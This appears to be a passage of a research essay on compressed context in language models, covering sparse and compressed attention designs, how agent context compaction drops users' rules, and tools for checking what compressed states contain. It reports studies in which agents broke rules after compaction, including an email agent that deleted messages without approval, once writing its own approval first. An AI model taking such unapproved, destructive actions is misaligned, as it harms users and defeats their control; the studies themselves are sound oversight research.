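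Other designs score a block by a summary of its keys. *Block Sparse Attention with Log-Linear Complexity* (2026) gives the average key as one example, but an average can hide a single relevant token. If one token in a block of 128 scores 10 and the rest score zero, the average is about 0.08, and the block ranks below one in which every token scores 0.5. Ranking blocks by their highest token score avoids this problem.

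Some tasks are hard for any method that selects from block summaries. Ye and colleagues study a task where a model must decide, for each number in a list, whether an earlier number cancels it out. They prove that a single layer that compresses each block into one summary needs a width that grows with the block size, while full attention can do the task with vectors of three numbers. The proof doesn't directly cover M3's index, which scores every token separately.

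M3 selects blocks separately for each query. If it skips the sample letter when retrieving clause 31, it can still use the letter's exact keys and values at a later step that requires them. But it can also fail to select the right block at that step, and then having the letter in the cache doesn't help.

Lai and colleagues tested the method on a 109-billion-parameter model and compared it with a full-attention model given the same training budget. After extra training on long texts, a converted version scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, while the full-attention model scored 72.0. On variable tracking, where the model follows a chain of assignments such as X = 5, Y = X, Z = Y, the scores were 96.8 and 97.8, respectively. These results suggest little loss on simple chains, although Lai and colleagues acknowledge a remaining gap in long-context retrieval.

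### The case for hybrids with enough full attention

MiniMax's experience with Text-01 doesn't show that every linear hybrid has the same weakness. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The ratio of linear to full-attention layers made little difference to how well the models predicted text, but recall improved with more full attention. The paper recommends three to six linear layers for each full-attention layer to match a transformer's recall. Text-01 used seven, just outside this range, so it may have had too few full-attention layers, though results from such small models don't establish what a much larger one needs.

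Kimi Linear (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the best-known hybrid claimed to outperform full attention. It has three linear layers for each full-attention layer, which removes about three quarters of the growing cache. Moonshot AI trained a version with 48 billion parameters, about 3 billion active for each token, and reported that it outperformed a full-attention model trained in the same way. Other companies have also adopted hybrids, including Tencent with Hunyuan-TurboS and Alibaba with Qwen3-Next.

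A hybrid model can plausibly support long chains of reasoning because its full-attention layers keep an entry for every token. At each step it writes, the model produces new queries and can use them to retrieve old details from those layers, even if the linear layers have blurred them. The linear layers may help too, since a single linear layer can learn to return thousands of stored pairs.

### DeepSeek's merged caches

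DeepSeek, another Chinese company, went further and reduced what nearly every layer keeps. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Flash with 284 billion parameters and Pro with 1.6 trillion. Apart from their first two layers, both alternate between two kinds of attention:

- **Compressed sparse attention** produces one cache entry for every 4 tokens. For each query, it selects the 512 most relevant entries in Flash or 1,024 in Pro.
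- **Heavily compressed attention** produces one entry for every 128 tokens and reads all of them.

Both also keep separate entries for the latest 128 tokens. A merged entry $C$ is a weighted sum of the entries $c_j$ for the tokens it replaces:

$$C=\sum_j w_j\odot c_j.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means each component of a vector has its own weight. The layer computes the weights from the tokens and their positions within the group, before any later question arrives. In the lighter form of compression, each entry draws on eight tokens and overlaps with its neighbour.

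At a million tokens, the cache takes about 2% of the space a common full-attention design would need. The system doesn't save the separate entries of merged tokens, so it can restore them only by running the original text through the model again. An earlier design, described in *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), also kept individual keys and values, because compressed ones alone might lose fine detail.

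How much detail survives probably depends on how many tokens are merged into each entry. A merged entry has 512 numbers and takes 4,608 bits. Identifying any four tokens takes only 68 bits, so a four-token entry has ample capacity. At 3.72 bits per token, 128 tokens of ordinary text contain about 476 bits. A 128-token entry would hold only about 340 bits if it used its capacity as efficiently as the vectors that Kuratov and colleagues found by searching. This comparison is rough because several layers can each store different details, but exact wording probably has to come mostly from the four-token entries.

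Pro was still good at using very long inputs. With a million tokens of context, it scored 83.5 on MRCR, a retrieval test, compared with 92.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On CorpusQA, which *DeepSeek-V4* describes as closer to real use, Pro scored 62.0, Opus 71.7 and Gemini 53.8. Pro's retrieval was stable up to 128,000 tokens but declined visibly beyond that.

The scores were much lower when the models answered without written reasoning:

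| Model | MRCR, direct answer | MRCR, most reasoning | CorpusQA, direct answer | CorpusQA, most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash | 37.5 | 78.7 | 15.5 | 60.5 |
| V4 Pro | 44.7 | 83.5 | 35.6 | 62.0 |

Both sets of answers relied on the same kind of cache, so missing information can't explain most of the poor direct answers. Written reasoning gave the models many more chances to query the cache and more computation to process what they retrieved. The comparison doesn't show whether the remaining errors came from compression, because it doesn't include a full cache.

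DeepSeek's next model merges fewer tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the first half of its 40 layers has one entry for every two tokens, apart from two layers with only a sliding window. The second half has one entry for every token. It saves space by sharing caches between layers and storing each number in about four bits. Three caches serve the first half and one serves the second, so the model stores

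$$3\times\tfrac12+1=2.5\text{ entries per token}.$$

The newer cache uses 890 bytes per token and 356 bytes per entry, including the part used for selection. V4 Flash has 21 layers with the lighter compression and 20 with the heavier, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). It therefore stores about 5.4 entries per token, most of them with more bits per number than the newer cache uses. As a result, the newer cache is about a quarter of the size of V4 Flash's, even though it keeps individual tokens more distinct.

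DeepSeek reports that the newer model performs better, but it also has nearly twice as many parameters and different training data. The improvement therefore doesn't show that merging tokens hurt V4.

### Which designs discard information

Over a long chain of reasoning, a model that saves memory by storing less of its context may lose information that a later step needs, whereas one that saves only computation, by reading part of the stored context at each step, can still read a different part at the next step.

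| Design | What it keeps of old text | Can a later query read an old token's own entry? |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | every token in every layer | yes |
| M3 | every token in every layer, but each query reads only selected blocks | yes |
| Text-01 and Kimi Linear | a fixed-size state in linear layers, every token in the others | only in the full-attention layers |
| Windowed hybrids tested for M2 | nothing outside the window in windowed layers, every token in the others | only in the full-attention layers |
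| DeepSeek V4 | one entry per 4 or 128 tokens | no, except for the latest 128 tokens |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | one entry per 2 tokens in the first half, one per token in the second | only in the second half |

Text-01, Kimi Linear and both DeepSeek models therefore discard some information as they run and can't recover it from their working state, though they could still reread a saved copy of the text. M3 loses nothing beyond ordinary rounding, but its cache grows as fast as a full-attention cache.

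### What the companies' comparisons can show

MiniMax's report of a reasoning deficit is credible partly because it concerns the company's own earlier design. But the company was also explaining to users why M2 didn't have a more efficient architecture. It gave no scores for the deficit, so nobody else can check how serious it was. Its published figures for windowed layers can't replace the missing scores, because those layers lose information in a different way.

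Comparing models with matched training is more informative, but small differences may still be due to chance. In the tests by Lai and colleagues, the sparse model trained from scratch scored 68.4 on a benchmark about web pages, while the full-attention model scored 55.6. Sparse attention is unlikely to have caused a 13-point gain by itself. If training runs can differ by several points for other reasons, a one-point difference in variable tracking is weak evidence about whether sparse attention harms reasoning.

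Kimi Linear's comparison also used matched training, but at a moderate scale, and MiniMax reported that its own problems became clear only in larger models. DeepSeek's results show that a very large model can work well with a heavily compressed cache, but without a matched full-attention model for comparison, we can't tell how much better it might have been with a full cache.

Researchers could test this more directly with chains of one to five links placed far apart in ordinary documents, using matched large models both with and without written reasoning. If single lookups succeed with probability $r$ and five-link chains with probability close to $r^5$, ordinary recall errors could explain the loss. A much steeper decline would suggest that the smaller memory also makes it harder for the model to work out what to look for next.

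## What repeated summarising does to an agent's instructions

Most widely used coding agents continue from a written summary when their context fills up, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues note in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). A written summary should be the easiest compressed state to check, because anyone can read it unless the provider encrypts it, as OpenAI does. But summaries still lose information and are especially likely to lose instructions about how the agent should behave.

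### One compaction cycle

The harness, the software that runs an agent, keeps a history of the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of its actions, such as the contents of files it has opened. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, define compaction formally. In practice, a cycle works as follows:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the history $H$. It starts compaction when the count $\ell(H)$ reaches a set share $\alpha$ of the context limit:
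$$\ell(H)\ge\alpha L_{\max}.$$
Most harnesses use 90 to 95%, which is at least 900,000 tokens for a model with a limit of one million.
2. It sends the history to a model, usually the one doing the task, and asks for a summary. A standard request from Anthropic asks for anything that would help the work continue, such as its current state and next steps. It doesn't mention the user's rules.
3. It replaces the history with the summary. Some harnesses also keep the latest turns or the system message, which contains the operator's standing instructions.
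4. The agent continues from the summary until the context fills up again. The model then writes the next summary from the previous one and whatever has happened since.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information a summary omits no longer reaches the model in later steps unless the agent finds it elsewhere.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, models summarised 100,000 tokens in about 350 to 860, an average compression of 182 times.

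### What agents do after a rule disappears

Wang and colleagues recreated an incident in which an agent reportedly deleted a user's emails after a compaction. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, but not to act until told. After one compaction at 100,000 tokens, a scripted user told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions. They produced 20 compacted sessions and continued each one five times, using a different phrase to tell the agent to continue each time.

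The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations. The instruction remained in only five of the 20 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 continuations without the instruction (37%) and in two of the 25 with it (8%). Each summary was shared by five continuations, so these figures are less certain than they would be with 100 independent sessions.

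Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested the same problem with more models and rules. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then did a series of harmless tasks before receiving a request that would break the rule. Chen ran nine such scenarios three times on each of seven models under seven conditions, for 1,323 sessions in total.

No model broke a rule while the full history was in its context. After one compaction, the models broke rules in 30% of sessions. The rate varied from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When the models were given no rule, they took the action it would have forbidden 47% of the time.

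The violation rate was 0% when the rule was still in the summary and 38% when it wasn't, according to a model that judged the summaries. Three other models rechecked 81 sessions and got rates of 0% and 40%.

Chen also edited summaries to test whether the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when Chen put it back. In a separate test, models continued from each other's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke them in 47% of sessions with its own summaries and 7% with GLM's. An agent can therefore seem more obedient than another only because its summaries are better.

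Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models have learned in training to refuse many requests that would break general safety rules, so they may still refuse after the rule has disappeared, whereas they have no other source for a particular company's spending limit.

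Chen's summaries were deliberately short. When Chen lowered the maximum length from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Few real summaries would be as short as 15 words, but Chen's sessions were also much shorter than those that normally trigger compaction.

### Which instructions survive

Wang and colleagues also measured how often summaries keep a user's constraints in sessions of realistic length. They wrote 15 constraints, such as "use metric, not imperial", and added each to the first user message of 50 long histories from each of three settings. The table shows the percentage of constraints that remained after one compaction. The "general" summary request is Anthropic's, and the other includes a section for the user's constraints and preferences.

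| How the history was shortened | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, general request | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, general request | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, request with a constraints section | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general request | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, request with a constraints section | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

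The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini. Wang and colleagues give an overall average of 17%, but the average was about 9% for summaries by open models and about 50% for those by GPT-5.4-mini.

The number of competing instructions may matter more than a lack of room, which can't explain the losses because a 20-token constraint would easily fit in a 600-token summary. The original research histories have a single user message, so a constraint there is part of the main request. The 100,000-token chats have about 257 user messages on average, and a constraint in the first message can easily look like part of a task that ended long ago.

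Constraints survived more often in shorter histories. In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% with histories of 10,000 tokens. With gpt-oss-120b and the constraints section, retention was 59% at 50,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000. Constraints that appeared later in the history also survived more often. At 100,000 tokens, the same model kept 36% of constraints from the start, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end.

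An old instruction can have little effect even when the full history is still in the context. Wang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b choose between two actions, one of which broke the constraint. With the uncompressed history, the model chose correctly 59 to 71% of the time, depending on the setting, compared with 46 to 51% when there was no constraint. It chose correctly at least 93% of the time when the constraint came directly after a summary.

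Wang and colleagues also tested 126 real constraints from software issues that coding agents had worked on, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. But gpt-oss-120b chose the right action in at least 80% of these cases, even with a method that kept fewer than 1% of the constraints. The model would probably have followed many of them without being told, so losing constraints doesn't always change behaviour.

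### Why task scores can stay the same

Although summaries lose so much, Salle and colleagues found that summarising more often did not always make agents worse at long tasks. They used three benchmarks in which agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs without seeing the source code, or train small language models, and varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 or for GPT-5.4, which averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at reproducing papers when the threshold was lowest, scoring 0.38, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or more. These results come from only a few tasks per benchmark, usually with two runs each.

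The summaries lost rules even though the request for a summary explicitly asked for lasting constraints. The program-building task had three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the summaries were missing 0.92 of these after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

Some of this increase probably comes from differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Opus also compacted less often, so the later averages come mostly from the two models that omit more.

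Salle and colleagues argue that losing details in a summary does unusually little harm in such benchmarks, because the goal stays fixed and the agent's work is saved in files. If a summary omits how a function works, the agent can open the file and read it. It can also reread clause 31 of the supply contract, as long as it still has the contract. But if the user said in conversation not to contact the supplier before Friday, the agent may have no other record of that instruction.

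Real coding sessions show the same difference. Summaries of 44 sessions kept 81% of the 269 user constraints. They lost only 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The 81% is much higher than the 17% that Wang and colleagues found, partly because the largest group was instructions about what to build, which describe the task itself.

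It is less clear how often a missing rule leads to a violation in ordinary work. In the program-building task, agents broke 0.6% of missing rules and 0.3% of rules still in the summary before the next compaction or the end of the run. In the coding sessions, they broke 29% of missing constraints that became relevant again and 19% of those the summary had kept. Both differences could be due to chance. Most of the Opus runs that broke a rule did so before the first compaction, so a summary can't have caused those violations.

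These results are compatible with Chen's, because Chen followed every compaction with a request to do something forbidden. In ordinary work, a missing constraint may never become relevant again, and about half of those in the coding sessions didn't. Chen's 38% is better read as the risk when an agent is asked to break a rule it no longer has than as the risk from each compaction.

### Whether the losses accelerate

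Colaco and Lahjouji predict that errors grow faster than linearly with repeated summarising, so each compaction adds more error than the one before. They reason that a mistake in one summary also affects the next one.

Simple repeated loss would have the opposite pattern. If each summary keeps a share $r$ of the facts that are left, the share lost after $n$ summaries is

$$1-r^n.$$

With $r=0.9$, the total loss is 10% after one summary, 19% after two, 27% after three and 34% after four. Each summary loses less than the one before because less remains. Losses would accelerate only if earlier mistakes made later ones more likely.

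Colaco and Lahjouji tested their prediction with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The model read a document containing twelve facts, one chunk at a time, and had to recall all twelve at the end. One version repeatedly replaced its memory with a summary. The other kept every chunk in an archive and retrieved the relevant one for each question. Recall stayed near 95% with the archive but was 33 to 56% with summaries.

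Summaries did worst when the model compacted most often, but they lost roughly half the facts at every frequency. The experiment therefore shows a large benefit from keeping the original, but not the predicted acceleration. It also used a much smaller model than most agents do.

The larger study by Salle and colleagues doesn't show acceleration either. The first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average. Over the next nine, the number missing rose by about 0.11 per compaction, and between the fifteenth and thirtieth it rose by less than 0.02. The increase has to slow eventually because there are only three rules to lose. Chen found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Losing 30% of the remaining rules each round would give about 76%, so acceleration isn't needed to explain this result, although the comparison is rough because a missing rule doesn't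 always lead to a violation.

### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask for a summary that keeps the user's constraints. Wang and colleagues added such an instruction to Anthropic's request and tested it on the chats. Retention rose from 1% to 25% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% with Qwen3-30B, but most constraints were still missing.

Compacting earlier might help because shorter histories lose fewer constraints, but it also means compacting more often. If a constraint has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction at 10,000 tokens, its chance of surviving ten compactions is $0.9^{10}\approx 35\%$. That is close to gpt-oss-120b's 36% after one compaction at 100,000 tokens. The estimate may be too pessimistic, since a constraint already in a summary could be easier to keep the next time.

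Saving the full history to disk lets an agent recover, in principle, any detail its summaries lose. Salle and colleagues tried this and included the file's location in each summary. This didn't improve task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

The archive worked much better for Colaco and Lahjouji because each of their questions specified a fact for the system to retrieve. An agent about to delete an email has no such question to prompt a search, so a saved history is a poor way to restore a rule that is no longer in its context. The history is still valuable to someone investigating afterwards.

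Storing constraints separately from the summary works better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting constraint to a list, which the harness then added to the end of every summary. The list contained 90 to 95% of the constraints. With it, gpt-oss-120b chose the right action 93 to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% from the summaries alone. It also did better than with the full history, because the list placed the constraints close to the next request.

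This test was fairly easy because the constraints began with "For the rest of this session", which people often leave implicit. The model also reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a company document that the agent had opened. The procedure adds constraints but has no step for removing ones the user later withdraws.

Chen's remedy, called pinning, stores the exact text of a rule outside the history and reinserts it after every compaction. Pinning took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. It didn't make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history. But pinning works only for rules that someone can state explicitly, and Chen found that an attacker who controls text the agent reads can sometimes get around it.

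The inbox experiment also suggests that pinning will be less reliable in longer tasks. When Wang and colleagues repeated the user's instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations, down from 30. In one case, it wrote its own approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The inbox agent had many more chances to go wrong than Chen's agents, which had to make only one decision about a request that clearly broke the rule.

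The harness can enforce some rules itself, so the model doesn't have to remember them. For example, it could block the delete tool until the user presses a button, which would work regardless of what was in the summary. The inbox experiment had no such block. Blocking works for actions that software can recognise, such as deleting a file or spending more than $100, but following an instruction to cite only primary sources would still depend on what the model has in its context.

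## Whether the contents of a compressed state can be read

A reader can see that a rule is missing from a written summary, but recurrent states and memory vectors are blocks of numbers, so checking them requires a tool that turns them into text or answers. Recovering the original wording gives the best evidence, because anyone with the compressor can run the recovered text through it and check whether it produces the same numbers. A classifier that tests for a single fact gives weaker evidence. A language model that describes the state in its own words gives the weakest evidence, because it can make things up.

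### Recovering text from a vector

Search systems often represent a whole passage by one vector, called an embedding, and find related passages by comparing vectors. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that an outsider can often recover the passage from its embedding. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproducibility study, describes how their method works:

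1. A trained model writes a first draft from the target vector $e$.
2. The original embedding model turns the draft into a vector $\hat e$.
3. A second trained model receives both vectors, the difference $e-\hat e$ and the draft, and writes a better draft.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

In the best setting, this recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, according to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026).

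A draft's vector can be close to the target even when its text differs from the original. After one round of correction on 32-token Wikipedia passages, the drafts' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the targets (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction), but no draft matched the original word for word. With an OpenAI embedding model, one round recovered 5.2% of passages of about 32 tokens and 1.4% of passages of about 81 tokens, although the similarity was slightly higher for the longer passages.

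These passages are also only 32 tokens long, or about 119 bits at the 3.72 bits per token that Kim measured for books. The 92% result is therefore weak evidence about a sixty-page contract.

If an attempt to recover text from a vector fails, the vector may not contain the text, or the recovery method may be poor. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore counts a model as invertible only if someone can find an inversion function in practice.

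### What injectivity proves

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer is injective with probability one, meaning that it gives any two different prompts different vectors at the last token. In principle, that single vector therefore identifies the entire prompt, which seems to settle the question in favour of small states.

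The proof takes two prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and looks at the squared distance between their last vectors as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2.$$

1. The operations in a transformer are smooth enough to make $h$ a real-analytic function, one that a power series describes around every point.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, such as a thin curve drawn on a plane.
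3. One can choose weights that give the two prompts different vectors, so $h$ is not zero everywhere.
4. Random starting weights land on the thin set with probability zero, and gradient descent doesn't move them onto it.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, which can hold unlimited information. For example, one could write any text, however long, as digits after a decimal point, with a different number for each text. A computer that stored only the first ten digits would lose everything after them. Similarly, the theorem guarantees that two vectors differ, but the difference may be smaller than the rounding error.

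The counting argument still applies to the numbers a computer stores. A 65,536-bit vector in Llama 3.1 8B can't be different for every possible text of 3,863 tokens, so some texts must share a vector. Nikolaou and colleagues themselves name quantization as a possible cause of such collisions.

They also searched for collisions among the vectors of 100,000 real prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any of the models they tested. Rounding the models' weights to 4 or 8 bits didn't produce any either. But vectors could pass this test while holding very little information about their prompts. If each vector held only 40 random bits determined by its prompt, there would be about 1.1 trillion possible values, and we would expect only 0.005 collisions among 5 billion pairs.

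Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers prompts exactly. It needs the vector at every position. To find the first token, it tries candidates from the vocabulary until one produces the first vector. It then keeps that token fixed and searches for the second in the same way. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens, taking 28 seconds on average. Ten of the prompts consisted of random tokens, so the algorithm can't have relied on guessing likely words.

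This is recovery from an uncompressed state, with one full vector for every token. The paper leaves recovery from the last vector alone to future work. It also concludes that when a tool fails to find something in a model's vectors, missing information isn't the reason. That conclusion doesn't apply to compressed states, where missing information may well be the reason.

### Testing for one fact with a probe

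A probe, the kind of small classifier that Yarden and colleagues used on Mamba, can test a state for one fact. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a compressed contract still records a ban on cancelling in the first year:

1. Collect 2,000 contracts, half with such a ban and half without.
2. Compress each one into a state $z$.
3. Use 1,500 of them to fit a weight for each number in the state, so that the following formula gives the probability of a ban:
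$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}.$$
4. Measure the accuracy on the other 500.

If the probe is right 95% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time, the states must contain information that correlates with the ban, though not necessarily the ban itself. If long contracts are more likely to include a ban, for example, the probe could do well by detecting length. The overseer can prevent this by adding or removing the ban at random, so that nothing else about the contract predicts it.

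A larger probe can also work out an answer that the state doesn't contain directly. If a state holds two dates, a powerful enough classifier could learn to subtract them, even if the model never does. Researchers often use simple linear probes for this reason, but a linear probe can miss a fact that the model stores in a more complicated form.

The standard objection to probing is that a probe may find information the model never uses. The probe learns its own way of reading the state, and the model's later layers may read it differently or not at all. In Mamba, for example, probes found the target digits several layers before the gates used them.

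A probe also detects only what it was trained to detect, so it would miss a first-year ban that the overseer hadn't thought to look for.

### Describing a state in words

A verbal decoder is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences, so an overseer doesn't need to build a separate classifier for each question.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to answer questions about a model's activations. The overseer inserts the activations into a prompt, next to a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?". The training data consisted of about a million examples, divided among questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of up to 20 tokens before or after the text that the activations came from.

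These decoders were tested on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, the model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The decoder named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, where the model followed hidden instructions, the decoder scored 59% and the best earlier method of that kind scored 52%.

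A third test used 100 invented people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food. The researchers trained models on biographies of these people, gave each model only a name, and asked the decoder about the person. The decoders for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained decoder, and the decoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. When asked directly, the open models answered over 80% of the questions correctly. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their decoders frequently guess wrong and answer even when they have little information.

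Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their system has two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a description of up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation $\hat h$. Training rewards both for making $\hat h$ close to $h$, and their score is the share of variation that the reconstruction explains:

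$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation, so the score is 0 for always predicting the average and 1 for a perfect copy. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers checked some descriptions against other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the team to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. In another test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-finished rhyme, converted the change back into an activation and added it to the model. The model then rhymed with the new word about half the time.

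Individual claims in the descriptions are often false. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, the results for Opus 4.6 were as follows:

| Kind of claim about the text | Share that was true |
|---|---|
| Its theme | 64% |
| A person, place or other named thing | 28% |
| A specific detail | 24% |

The verbalizer's false claims were usually related to the subject of the text. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, it named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and repeated points. An overseer could learn this way that a state concerns a supply contract, but probably not whether the contract bars cancellation for twelve months or three.

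The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026), produces concepts instead of sentences. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how activations affect the model's later output, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies what the model is ready to put into words. Because it measures effects, the lens is less open than a probe to the objection that the model doesn't use the information detected.

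Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked these representations, Claude still conversed normally and recalled simple facts but lost its higher-order abilities. A stored fact might therefore influence an answer without appearing in the lens. A list of concepts such as "buyer", "cancel" and "year" also wouldn't show whether the contract permits or forbids cancellation.

Karvonen and colleagues and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their decoders on activations from individual tokens, not on memory vectors or recurrent states. This difference matters because a compressed state has to hold whatever the model will need from the original input, while a transformer can look up in its cache what the activation at one token leaves out. The autoencoder would also be slow at reading a compressed state, since it writes up to 500 tokens for each activation. Its developers consider it impractical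 to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Telling a reading from a guess

A decoder trained on ordinary text learns what it usually contains. If a state records only that a document is a supply contract, the decoder can still write a fluent cancellation clause with a typical notice period. The clause may even be correct, although the state did not contain it.

How much a correct reading proves depends on how easy the detail was to guess. Let $g$ be the probability that the decoder would give the right detail even if the state didn't contain it. If the decoder always reports stored details correctly, a correct reading changes the odds as follows:

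$$\frac{P(\text{stored}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{not stored}\mid\text{correct})}=\frac{P(\text{stored})}{P(\text{not stored})}\times\frac{1}{g}.$$

Suppose the odds start even, and the decoder would guess a first-year ban half the time. A correct reading raises the odds to 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. If the detail is instead a random eight-digit number, a correct reading raises the odds to 100 million to 1.

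Training on reconstruction may not make a decoder's descriptions true, even though a false description should produce the wrong activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests this by changing the descriptions, written by Claude after reading the text, that the verbalizer and reconstructor learn from before the main training. The researchers trained one system for Qwen2.5-7B from ordinary descriptions and another from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. By the end, the first scored 0.70 on reconstruction and the second 0.68, but 99.3% of the second system's claims were false.

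The ordinary system wasn't much more accurate. The share of its claims that were true fell from 21% to 7.6% during reconstruction training. The model and its training set were small, and its descriptions were far less accurate than those for Opus 4.6.

The essay suggests two explanations. A description usually quotes the last token correctly, which may be enough to recover most of the activation. In a side experiment, a system trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last token, reached 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may vary with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn to decode. In either case, accurate reconstruction doesn't mean that the sentences are true.

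Training did remove some useless content. When the researchers ended every training description with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed, the system dropped the sentence within 100 training steps. A fixed sentence takes up space without providing any information about the activation. A wrong detail that fits the subject can still help the reconstructor, so training is less likely to remove it.

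An overseer can separate reading from guessing by planting details that nobody could guess:

1. Take an ordinary contract and replace one detail with a value chosen at random. For example, set the length of the ban to anything from 1 to 64 weeks.
2. Compress the contract and give the decoder only the state.
3. Ask how long the ban lasts.
4. Repeat with many contracts and many kinds of detail, choosing a new random value each time.

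If the state contains nothing about the value, the decoder will be right 1 time in 64 on average, or 1.6%, because the value was chosen at random and knowledge of contracts doesn't help predict it. If the decoder is right 80% of the time, Fano's inequality implies that the state holds at least $0.8\times 6-0.72\approx 4.1$ of the value's 6 bits.

For an ordinary detail, the same 80% could mean much less. Suppose 70% of contracts have a first-year ban, and the decoder guesses with 70% accuracy when it finds nothing in the state. If it reads the detail correctly in a share $s$ of contracts and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is $r=s+(1-s)g$, which gives

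$$s=\frac{r-g}{1-g}=\frac{0.8-0.7}{1-0.7}\approx 0.33.$$

It has really read the detail in only a third of the contracts.

Some of the evidence on compression already meets this standard. Kuratov and colleagues recovered random words from a single vector, a result that guessing can't explain. Among tests of verbal decoders, the one with 100 invented people comes closest to meeting the standard, but the models had learned the facts about these people in training rather than from the input.

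Details planted in an input to test what its compressed state retains should look ordinary, because a compressor might keep a conspicuous code while losing the clauses around it. An unusual but believable number of weeks is a fairer test than such a code. If a decoder can't recover a detail, the state may still contain it, and a better decoder might find it. Asking the model that normally works from the state about the detail is a useful second check.

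### Stored information that a model ignores

Even a decoder that passes the planted-detail test shows only what a state contains, which may differ from what the model uses. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) studied how much models use their internal vectors in latent reasoning, where a model works through a problem in vectors instead of written steps. In the main method they tested, the model first learns to write out its steps. Training then replaces one more step with a vector every five epochs (passes through the training data).

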